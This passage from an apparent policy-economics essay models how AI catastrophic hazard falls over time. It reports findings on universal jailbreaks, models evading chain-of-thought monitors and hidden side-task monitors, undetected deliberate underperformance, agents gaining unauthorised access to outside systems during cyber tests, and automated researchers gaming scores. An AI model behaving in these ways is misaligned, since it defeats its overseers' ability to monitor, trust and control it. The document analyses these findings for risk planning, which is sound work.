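A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or about 1 percent when changes are small. Suppose hazard per unit at the frontier rises by 10 log points in a year, and the gain in capability alone would have raised it by 30. The passage of time must then have lowered it by 20, so g is 20 percent. A model with today's abilities would carry 18 percent less hazard next year, but someone who looked only at the frontier would see hazard rising and conclude that waiting had no value.

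Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, makes the common complaint that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so risk is going up. If he is right, the second term of the equation is larger than the first, which can be true even when g is high.

The holder of an allowance also needs κ, because people will want to use the stronger models. The scheduling rule covers this case by making hazard proportional to x^m. Hazard per unit is then proportional to x^(m-1), so κ equals m - 1 if we measure capability in logarithms. If the 30 log points came from a doubling of capability, m is about 1.43. With a curvature of 0.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and a g of 20 percent, risk spending should grow by 6 percent a year, compared with 14 percent if m were 1.

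Watching the frontier for longer doesn't separate g from κ if capability grows by the same amount every year, because time and capability then rise together. If hazard rises by 10 log points a year, capability might be adding 30 and time subtracting 20, or capability might be adding 10 and time subtracting nothing, among other combinations. Separating the two effects requires holding capability fixed, for example by testing an old model behind new defences or comparing it with a newer model that performs equally well.

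Anthropic's own figures show how hard it is to match models this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, so comparing them comes close to holding capability fixed. But the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide. If each point added 2 log points of hazard, an illustrative figure, the interval would span about 22 log points of hazard, more than a year's fall at a g of 20 percent. The errors may partly cancel when the models are tested on the same benchmarks.

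### The choice of unit

Capability has no natural unit, so it is often measured by task length, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed this method. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applied it to cyber security in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that task length was doubling at least every eight months or so, a pace that would increase it eightfold in two years.

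Suppose that hazard doubles while task length grows eightfold and a capability index rises from 150 to 165. Hazard per hour of task length then falls to a quarter of its former level, but hazard per index point rises about 1.8-fold. Two analysts could therefore report opposite trends from the same facts, depending on which capability measure they used.

The index is especially unsuitable for such a ratio because its zero is arbitrary. Anthropic's version gives one model from 2024 a score of 130 by convention. If the designers had subtracted 140 from every score, the same progress would raise the index from 10 to 25, and hazard per point would fall by a fifth.

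Measuring at a fixed capability avoids this problem. If a model's abilities stay the same, so do its task length and its index score, and hazard falls by the same proportion in either unit. So g doesn't depend on the unit, although κ and the curvature η do. A planner who combines them must use one unit throughout, and that unit should track what people gain from AI. Task length may be a poor choice, since a model that can do eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily eight times as useful as one that can do one-hour tasks.

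### Effort needed to defeat safeguards

The most striking sign that hazard per unit of capability is falling comes from AISI's attempts to break safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many such requests. AISI's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. This took ten minutes with an already public method on the older system, but more than seven hours and a new method on the newer one, or about 40 times the effort.

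If hazard were inversely proportional to effort, this result would imply a g of more than 700 percent a year, which is not believable. Extra effort stops only the attackers who give up before succeeding. If 90 percent of attackers would give up before seven hours, the better safeguard stops at most 90 percent of them, and the remaining tenth may be the most skilled and determined. One successful attacker can also share the method with others. However, AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

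Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. AISI found that some recent models could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Safeguards were usually weaker outside biology, even within the same model. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

More capable models weren't reliably better defended. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. This weakens the assumption that g is exogenous, because the fall in hazard came from particular companies' work on defences and could stop if they did less of it.

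The hazard of a given capability also depends on who has it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. Open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, according to outside data cited by AISI. A capability that is well safeguarded when it first appears may therefore become available without safeguards within a year. If people who want to misuse AI switch to the least protected system, stronger safeguards on other systems will do little to reduce total hazard.

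AISI argues that safeguards give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread, a period it calls an "adaptation buffer". The value of g in later years therefore depends on whether anyone uses that time to prepare.

### Defences in cyber security and biology

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer can offer a more capable model without offering more dangerous capabilities. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with additional safeguards. One system screens all traffic for signs of cyber activity, and a second model helps decide whether to block flagged traffic. Most products pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks even though it is stronger at other work.

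If the safeguards fail, users can access the model's full capability. In tests without the safeguards, Mythos 5.1 built complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts against known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Anthropic considers a jailbreak of its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than the strength of the safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path on which Mythos Preview ran for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological misuse. If a safeguard removes 99 percent of misuse hazard where it is active but is missing from 5 percent of use, about 6 percent of the hazard remains, six times as much as with full coverage. Improving the safeguard further would barely help until someone closed the gap.

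The same tools can help defenders. Fable 5.1 lets all its users search source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sells a product that scans companies' code and suggests patches. But these tools lower catastrophic hazard only when operators use them to fix the systems whose failure would be catastrophic. A better measure of this part of g than the tools' availability would be how long power companies and hospitals take to install a patch, compared with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw.

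In biology, the need for defences is growing along with capability. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a later Anthropic exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for demanding research. Graders judged that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so this is not evidence that the model could produce a weapon. But if misuse hazard grew in proportion to the work saved, safeguards would have to let through 44 percent less misuse to keep the hazard from rising.

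### Misbehaviour and the ability to detect it

Other tests measure whether models themselves behave badly. OpenAI ran a like-for-like comparison of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra is also more capable, so if capability makes serious misbehaviour more likely, the rate at a fixed level of capability fell by more than half.

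However, misbehaviour is flagged only if a monitor notices it, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Many models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a monitoring system can read for signs of misconduct. Astra includes less incriminating information there than Sol did and has more control over what it writes. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of the overall decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

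These two findings could cancel out. If monitors miss 10 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 20 percent of Astra's, but Astra misbehaves half as often, the same amount goes undetected in both models, even though the number of flags falls by 56 percent. These miss rates are invented, and how far the problem affects OpenAI's comparison depends on how much its flags relied on written reasoning.

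OpenAI interprets the findings more favourably. They come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade its monitors, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI has also seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. But Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tests, and it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

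The trend might continue even if Astra itself is safe. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. If they do, a new model might be no more capable than an old one but harder to monitor. Hazard could then rise at a fixed capability, which would make g negative.

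Anthropic's results also improved on the whole in its automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude models through thousands of simulated scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported the best results so far. In September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, and later that month Opus 5.5 set a new best, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have nearly equal capability scores, so Opus 5's better audit results suggest progress at a fixed level of capability, although the two models belong to different classes and were released close together.

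Some results went the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that when the company tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Monitoring of actual use inside Anthropic shows no clear trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Because these figures are only upper bounds, the rate could have changed a lot between the two models, and each bound still allows nearly 1,000 cases in ten million completions. Anthropic judged that the models were trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing goals of their own.

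One test, LinuxArena, comes close to measuring the two terms of the equation separately. A model tries to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had replaced its monitor with a stronger one in the meantime. Mythos Preview had escaped detection in up to 15 percent of attempts against the old monitor. Against the new one, Mythos 5.1 escaped in 22 percent of attempts with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9 percent with it on. If the ratio of 1.6 to 2.1 refers to the new monitor for both models, Mythos Preview would now escape in only about 7 to 14 percent of attempts. In that case, the better monitor lowered hazard at a fixed capability, but the stronger model more than offset this when its written reasoning was off.

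### Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic also publishes an overall rating of the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. In June, the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, 2026) also called the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

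The rating was still "very low" for Opus 5 in July and was "low", one step higher, for Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic had raised the rating in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and kept it for Opus 5.5, so the change does not reflect a comparison of the two models. The company cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber security tests and said that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was again "low".

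The August report covered models that Anthropic had already rated, so the assessed risk rose while the models stayed the same. This is a reason to raise the estimate of today's hazard, h0, but it is little evidence about g. The two parameters affect a schedule differently. With constant curvature, doubling h0 halves capability use in every year but doesn't change when the risk allowance is used. For a single large step, doubling h0 doubles the risk counted against the step and, with g at 20 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, lengthens the best wait by about four years.

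The ratings aren't numerical, so nobody can calculate a rate of change from them. Outside checks are also limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during the company's review. The public may also lack access to the systems that matter most. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping one apparently stronger model internal.

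### Incidents on real systems

The incidents behind the new rating took place during tests of cyber capability. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. A few days later, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately provided a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had intentionally switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all these cases.

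The incidents prove that a test failure can have effects outside the test. None of them was a catastrophe, and they don't show how often a model with its safeguards on would cause such effects. They also don't establish that hazard is rising at a fixed capability, because more capable agents, more testing and a more careful search for incidents would each raise the number recorded.

The count depended partly on which transcripts were searched. Anthropic found its first three cases in a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts. Later, while preparing material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026.

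Even a perfect count would be too small to reveal a trend. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of that to three times as high. An analyst would need roughly 210 incidents in the first year and 175 in the second to distinguish a fall of 20 percent a year from no fall at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming equal amounts of testing and equally careful searching in both years. A society would probably stop to fix the problem before that many serious incidents had occurred.

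### From indirect measures to catastrophic hazard

Nobody can measure catastrophic hazard by counting catastrophes. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the probability of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90 percent; at half that hazard, it is about 95 percent. A quiet decade would therefore barely distinguish the two hazards, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of falling risk.

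Each indirect measure covers only part of what leads to a catastrophe. A person or AI system has to attempt serious harm, safeguards have to fail to stop the attempt, and it has to succeed on an enormous scale before others can stop it. Hazard is roughly the product of the chances of these events. Jailbreak tests provide evidence about whether safeguards hold, and audits provide evidence about how often models attempt something harmful. Neither measures whether society could contain the damage.

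Test results may also not carry over to the situations that matter. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, κ is not a constant, and a relationship fitted to past models might not hold for the next one.

Hazard also comes from several sources, and its overall rate of decline slows as the fast-improving ones shrink. Suppose that half of today's hazard per unit of capability comes from misuse and falls at a continuously compounded rate of 40 percent a year, while the other half comes from misalignment and doesn't fall. The total initially falls at 20 percent a year. After five years, misuse accounts for only 12 percent of the remaining hazard and the total is falling at less than 5 percent a year, so even an accurate measurement of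 g today would be a poor forecast of its later value.

The evidence that hazard is falling is stronger for misuse of the best-defended closed models than for hazard overall. The behavioural results on misalignment are encouraging, but they come mostly from the developers, and monitoring may be getting less reliable. Future progress also depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody appears to have measured, and on how much of that research AI systems can do. A g of 20 percent is therefore better treated as an optimistic case than a central one.

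### The cost of overestimating the fall

If a holder plans on a g of 20 percent but the true rate is 5 percent, hazard per unit after five years will be 78 percent of its present level instead of the expected 37 percent. If the holder still uses AI as much as planned, the risk in year five will be e^(0.15 × 5), or about 2.1, times the planned risk.

The table applies this error to the earlier ten-year schedule, with an allowance of 0.10 and a discount rate of 3 percent. It assumes that the holder follows the planned path of capability use and never discovers the mistake.

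| η | Allowance used after five years, planned | Allowance used after five years, actual | Cumulative hazard after ten years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 52% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1 | 54% | 79% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 92% | 0.20 | 18% |

The true chance of catastrophe is roughly two to two and a half times the 9.5 percent that the plan allowed. The total overshoot is greatest at a curvature of 0.5, because that plan postpones most AI use to the years when the forecast is least accurate. At a curvature of 2, the holder exceeds the limit sooner, after 5.4 years rather than 6.9.

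Discovering the error halfway through limits the risk only if the holder then cuts AI use sharply. The holder could use about 22 percent of the capability planned for the last five years with a curvature of 0.5, or about 7 percent with a curvature of 2. People and businesses that relied on AI would have to give most of it up at short notice, which might make a government more likely to raise the limit than to enforce it.

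In the earlier two-period example, overlooking progress was a worse mistake than wrongly expecting it, but the holder there always knew the current hazard and so never exceeded the allowance. A holder who can't observe hazard and expects it to fall 5 percent will forgo some benefits and leave part of the allowance unused if it falls 20 percent, whereas one who expects 20 percent and gets 5 will break the limit that the allowance was supposed to guarantee.

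A holder who can't decide between the two rates should plan on a rate below their average of 12.5 percent, and the further ahead the schedule extends, the lower that rate should be. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected hazard per unit after five years is 57 percent of today's, the same as if it had fallen by 11 percent a year. The equivalent rate is slightly below 10 percent over ten years and about 8 percent over twenty, because the possibility of slow progress accounts for a growing share of the expected hazard.

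## When safety progress depends on using AI

In the schedules so far, the hazard falls independently of what the holder of the allowance does. This is probably only partly true. Researchers learn some of what they know about AI safety by building and using AI, so a holder who stops using AI while waiting for it to become safer may also stop some of the safety progress.

Suppose hazard per unit has been falling by 20 percent a year, but three quarters of that fall depends on research budgets and experience that would disappear if AI use stopped. If the holder halted AI use, hazard would fall by only 5 percent a year. The holder therefore needs to know how much of the progress depends on using AI before deciding to wait.

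### Three sources of falling hazard

Some progress comes with time, whatever the holder decides, as software companies patch their systems, health agencies get better at detecting outbreaks, and mathematicians develop theory. Other progress requires money and compute (the chips and electricity that run AI), and compute used for safety research can't be used to serve customers. A third kind comes from experience with stronger systems, because some failures appear only in more capable models, and these models can also do more of the safety research.

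Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines the three sources in one equation for the growth of safety knowledge. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that a lab gives to safety research. Both halves can become more productive as the lab's models become more capable, although Gan's basic scenario holds productivity constant.

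How a lab uses its compute then matters as much as how long it waits. Under Gan's assumptions, a lab that pauses development for a year and keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety lowers all later hazard by 64 percent. The reduction rises to 89 percent if the lab also moves its capability-research compute into safety, and falls to 40 percent if it gives all its compute to customers. These assumptions rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements of safety research.

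### When people learn only by building and using AI

In the opposite case to exogenous progress, experience is the only source. Let X be the total amount of capability so far, either in unit-years of use or in units gained by building stronger models, and suppose that hazard per unit depends on nothing else:

h = h0 e^(-φX).

Here φ is the learning rate, the proportional fall in hazard that comes with each unit. A small further amount dX uses up h dX of the allowance. Adding these amounts from zero to X gives

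H = (h0/φ) (1 - e^(-φX)).

The result does not depend on time. If h0 is 0.02 and φ is 0.1, ten unit-years of AI add 0.126 to cumulative hazard whether people use them over five years or fifty. Even without the exponential form, the total risk of reaching a given X is the same at any speed as long as hazard per unit depends only on X. This holds even if hazard rises with X because stronger models are more dangerous.

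Waiting therefore doesn't make AI safer in this case. An allowance of 0.10 covers 6.9 unit-years of AI use, compared with five if nobody learned anything, and saving the allowance doesn't increase that total. The allowance is again like a mine with a fixed amount of ore, and discounting makes it better to use it sooner. If φ were 0.2, total hazard could never exceed 0.10, so this allowance would not limit AI use.

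Waiting can add risk, because slower development adds months of state hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a lab halves the share of compute it gives to capability research and reaches the final capability level after 22.1 months instead of 18. Safety knowledge in the example grows with time, so the extra four months lower hazard at the final level by about 30 percent. If safety knowledge grew only with capability, the delay would not lower that hazard.

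### A credit for early use

If hazard falls with both time and experience, so that h = h0 e^(-gt - φX), early use has a cost and a benefit. One more unit of capability uses up h of the allowance, but it also lowers all later hazard by the proportion φ. If the holder plans to spend an amount A of the allowance later, this saves φA. The scheduling rule becomes

U'(x) = λ e^(ρt) (h - φA).

The term φA is a credit for learning. If the hazard h is 0.02, the remaining allowance A is 0.10 and φ is 0.1, the credit is 0.01, half the hazard. The credit shrinks as the holder spends the allowance and falls to zero for the last unit, because no later use remains to benefit from the lesson. Learning by use is therefore a reason to spend some of the allowance early.

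The formula can also be used to test a common argument for releasing models quickly, that what the world learns from a release outweighs the risk. A release fully offsets its own risk only if φA is at least as large as h. In the example, each unit-year of use would have to lower all later hazard by 20 percent. A lesson that one company keeps to itself counts only in part, because it does not make other companies' AI safer.

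In the two-period example, the best way to spend the allowance depends on the source of progress. With an allowance of 50 and an exogenous halving of hazard, the holder used 33.3 units of capability in each period. Suppose instead that each unit used in the first period lowers second-period hazard by 0.015, so that using 33.3 units would also halve it. The holder should now use about 40 units in the first period, which lowers second-period hazard to 0.40 and leaves enough allowance for about 25 units. A holder who mistook this progress for exogenous and used only 33.3 units in the first period would lose 3 percent of the attainable benefit. One who used no AI in the first period would lose 56 percent, because hazard would not have fallen.

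### Progress that has to be bought

The American shale gas industry shows how a resource owner might invest in better technology before using much of the resource. *Booming gas* (Meier and Quaas, 2021) recounts that drillers sank the first shale well in 1821, but the gas remained too expensive to extract on a large scale until around 2000. Companies spent decades developing hydraulic fracturing and horizontal drilling. Shale's share of American gas production then rose from 8 percent in 2007 to 69 percent in 2018.

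In the model Meier and Quaas built to explain this, companies choose how much to invest in cheaper extraction. Investment rises before they start using the shale deposit, because the date when the technology will become profitable is approaching. It falls once shale is the only gas they extract. Meier and Quaas also mention an older model by Rausser, in which mining companies learn by doing, and note that its prices behave much as they do under exogenous progress. But waiting has a very different effect when companies learn by doing, because they stop learning if they stop mining.

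The same reasoning applies to when the holder of an allowance should fund safety research. Lowering all later hazard by 1 percent saves 1 percent of A, the allowance not yet used. While the holder waits, A stays the same and the value of each unit of it rises at the discount rate, ρ, so safety research becomes more valuable every year. After AI use begins, research keeps gaining value only while the holder uses less than a fraction ρ of the remaining allowance a year. A plan that saves the allowance while the safety budget stays flat or shrinks is therefore hard to justify, unless most safety progress comes from elsewhere.

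In the two-period example with an allowance of 50, such research raises the total benefit from 3,750 to 4,167 if it halves the second-period hazard. The holder should be willing to give up as much as 417 in benefit for it, or 11 percent of the benefit without it. If nobody funds the research, the hazard doesn't fall and the holder gains nothing by having saved.

Policy also affects how much private companies invest. Meier and Quaas find that a carbon tax lowers investment in shale technology because companies expect to sell less gas. A long ban on AI use could discourage private safety research in the same way, whereas a charge on the hazard from AI use would encourage it.

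### Bostrom's multiphase model

Developers can build a system and study it before they deploy it widely, and so learn from it without taking all of its risk. Bostrom includes this possibility in a second model, which has several phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AI system they could launch. Safety progress is moderate during this phase because researchers can study only weaker systems and don't yet know how the final one will work.

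Phase 2 begins once the system exists, with what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Researchers can now test the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months and stays fast for about another year. Because researchers solve the easiest problems first, progress then slows to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years and finally becomes very slow.

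Time spent early in Phase 2 therefore improves safety more than time spent earlier or later. Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should often reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

The next table shows an example calculated with his formula for life expectancy. The launch risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year until the system exists. It then falls at a yearly rate of 90 percent for three months, 50 percent for the next year, and 10 percent after that. All these rates are judgments. The best pause is 15 months in both rows.

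| Time until the system exists | Life expectancy with a 15-month pause | Life expectancy without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,167 years | 700 years |
| 5 years | 1,104 years | 875 years |

If developers can build the system immediately, the pause cuts the launch risk from 50 to 14 percent. At the Phase 1 rate, the same reduction would take 12 years, during which about a quarter of the people in the model would die of ordinary causes.

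Moving quickly is a good strategy only if the pause happens. In the example, hurrying adds 63 years of life expectancy if developers pause afterwards and subtracts 175 if they don't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a pause is above about 73 percent. Bostrom recognizes that the pause may not happen. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he thinks present leads are a few months. Someone who recommends speed because of the safety windfall should therefore be able to say who will enforce the pause.

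Bostrom sees other drawbacks to pausing before the system exists. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, causing capability to jump when it ends. If an early pause seems pointless in hindsight, people may refuse a later one that would do more good.

The model assumes that all the danger comes from the launch, which is hard to accept after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents reached real computer systems during tests. Suppose that keeping the system under study carries a risk of 2 percent a year. In the table's first row, the launch risk falls from 28 to 14 percent during the year of fast progress, so pausing for that year is still well worth the added risk. In the following year the launch risk falls only from 14 to 12.7 percent, which is less than the risk added by waiting, so a longer pause would raise the total risk.

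A risk allowance may still require the longer pause or forbid the launch. An allowance of 0.10 permits a launch risk of at most 9.5 percent, even if the holder has used none of it on building and studying the system. At the slower rate, the risk would take almost four more years to fall from 14 percent to that level.

Studying the system also shows researchers how dangerous it is. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by another 20 percent. The best plan is then a rule that allows an early launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. Such a rule is useful only if the people in charge will follow it when the results are bad.

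### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do safety research, money could buy some of the progress that would otherwise have to come from experience. The most direct evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

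Five copies of Claude worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and shared the results. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. The best method for each problem closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that Claude had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

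For seven of the ten problems, the study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored Claude because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 percent, but that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

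The cost may matter more to a planner than who won. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run with five copies therefore costs less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training. A holder who is waiting to spend the allowance could buy a lot of this kind of research with existing models.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This suggests that a model can do useful safety research on a system more capable than itself. However, the two models were only two points apart on a capability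 index (156 and 158), so the test provides little evidence about much larger differences.

The stronger model also had to exist before Sonnet 5 could work on it, so this part of the study supports a pause between building a system and deploying it, as Bostrom recommends, more than a pause before building it. The results on small models give some support to an earlier pause, because the methods still worked on larger models. But those larger models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards.

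The study covers only failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only during days of independent work, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. If measurable failures made up 60 percent of the hazard and automated research removed four fifths of that portion, total hazard would fall by 48 percent. Eliminating the remaining measurable failures would remove only another 12 percentage points.

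*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes what could go wrong when AIs do research that people can't easily check. AIs trained to satisfy human reviewers may make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Ten reviewers who each have a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw have a one in ten billion chance of all missing it if their errors are independent, but a 10 percent chance if they share the same blind spot. Measured hazard might then fall much faster than real hazard, and the holder would overestimate g.

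Some of these problems have already appeared on a small scale. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts from their results. In most of them, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes and that researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions.

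### Progress without stronger models

Much safety work doesn't seem to need stronger models. Even in Bostrom's Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory and devise methods that may carry over to stronger ones. Bengio's team derived its upper bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor without building a powerful one. Hospitals and power companies can patch their software, and governments can prepare for outbreaks, however capable the best model is.

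Better evaluation may be the most useful work to do while waiting. Anthropic concluded from an earlier study of automated researchers that the main bottleneck was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Researchers can develop many such measures on today's models. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that automated researchers could test and improve the evaluation methods people need before they can trust automated research more widely. This progress could speed itself up without a more capable model, at least for a while.

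People could also keep using existing models during a pause in building stronger ones. They would keep finding new failures in a model that millions of them use every day, and developers could keep fixing those failures. The holder would lose only the part of φ that comes from greater capability. A holder who stops all AI use to save the allowance also loses the part that comes from using existing models.

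The main weakness of this case is that early work may not apply to later systems. A proof or test may depend on features that the next generation of models lacks. Gan's comparison of early and late pauses also depends on whether early work still applies, because early learning is worth less if stronger models make much of it obsolete.

### Signs of which source dominates

Past trends can't separate the three sources, just as they couldn't separate g from κ. The planner needs cases in which only one of time, the safety budget and capability changed.

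One such case is an old model that its developer no longer updates. If attackers can do less harm with it each year, outside defences must be improving, and the holder will benefit from that even while waiting. If the model stays just as dangerous while newer ones become safer, outside progress is contributing little.

Comparing companies with equally capable models but different safety budgets gives evidence about how spending affects safety. AISI's results already suggest that defences against misuse depend more on developers' effort than on models' capability. No similar comparison appears to exist for misalignment.

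With automated research, a planner could run a cleaner experiment by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same safety problem and the same budget. If the stronger model finds much better methods, waiting without building it would mean going without those methods. Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether this would happen, because Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 worked on different problems.

Most of the learning can happen before the next model is built if safety methods developed on one generation keep working on the next. But if each new model has serious failures that earlier tests missed, researchers are learning mainly from experience, and the time to pause is after building a system and before deploying it.

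A regulator could also arrange a short trial pause in capability research, keep the safety budget constant, and check whether safety results keep improving at the same rate. Until such evidence exists, the g in a plan to wait should include only the progress the holder has good reason to expect during the wait.

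## What waiting costs and how much time there is

A pause in AI development uses up some of the risk allowance, because existing models remain dangerous during it. Waiting lowers the total risk only if safety improves fast enough to outweigh the risk from those models. In one scenario that an economist worked out in detail, safety improves fast enough early in the development of very powerful AI but not near the end, and rivals limit the delay to about a year.

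### How a pause uses up the allowance

A pause stops step hazard, because nobody is advancing to a stronger model. State hazard continues for as long as people use the existing ones. If state hazard is w a year when the pause begins and falls at the rate g, a pause of T years uses up

w (1 - e^(-gT)) / g

of the allowance. With w at 0.01 and g at 20 percent, a five-year pause uses 0.032, about a third of an allowance of 0.10, and even an endless pause would use only 0.05. If g is 5 percent, the pause exhausts the allowance after about 14 years and leaves nothing for the stronger model. A holder can therefore keep saving only if w/g is smaller than R. The alternative is to withdraw the existing models too, and lose both their services and what researchers learn from them.

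### Why faster progress can be safer

Suppose AI has to pass through a range of capability in which state hazard is 0.01 a month, and crossing the range adds a step hazard of 0.05. If the crossing takes ten months, the total hazard is 0.15. If it takes five months, the total is 0.10, and if it takes twenty, 0.25. Without any safety progress, slowing down increases the total hazard.

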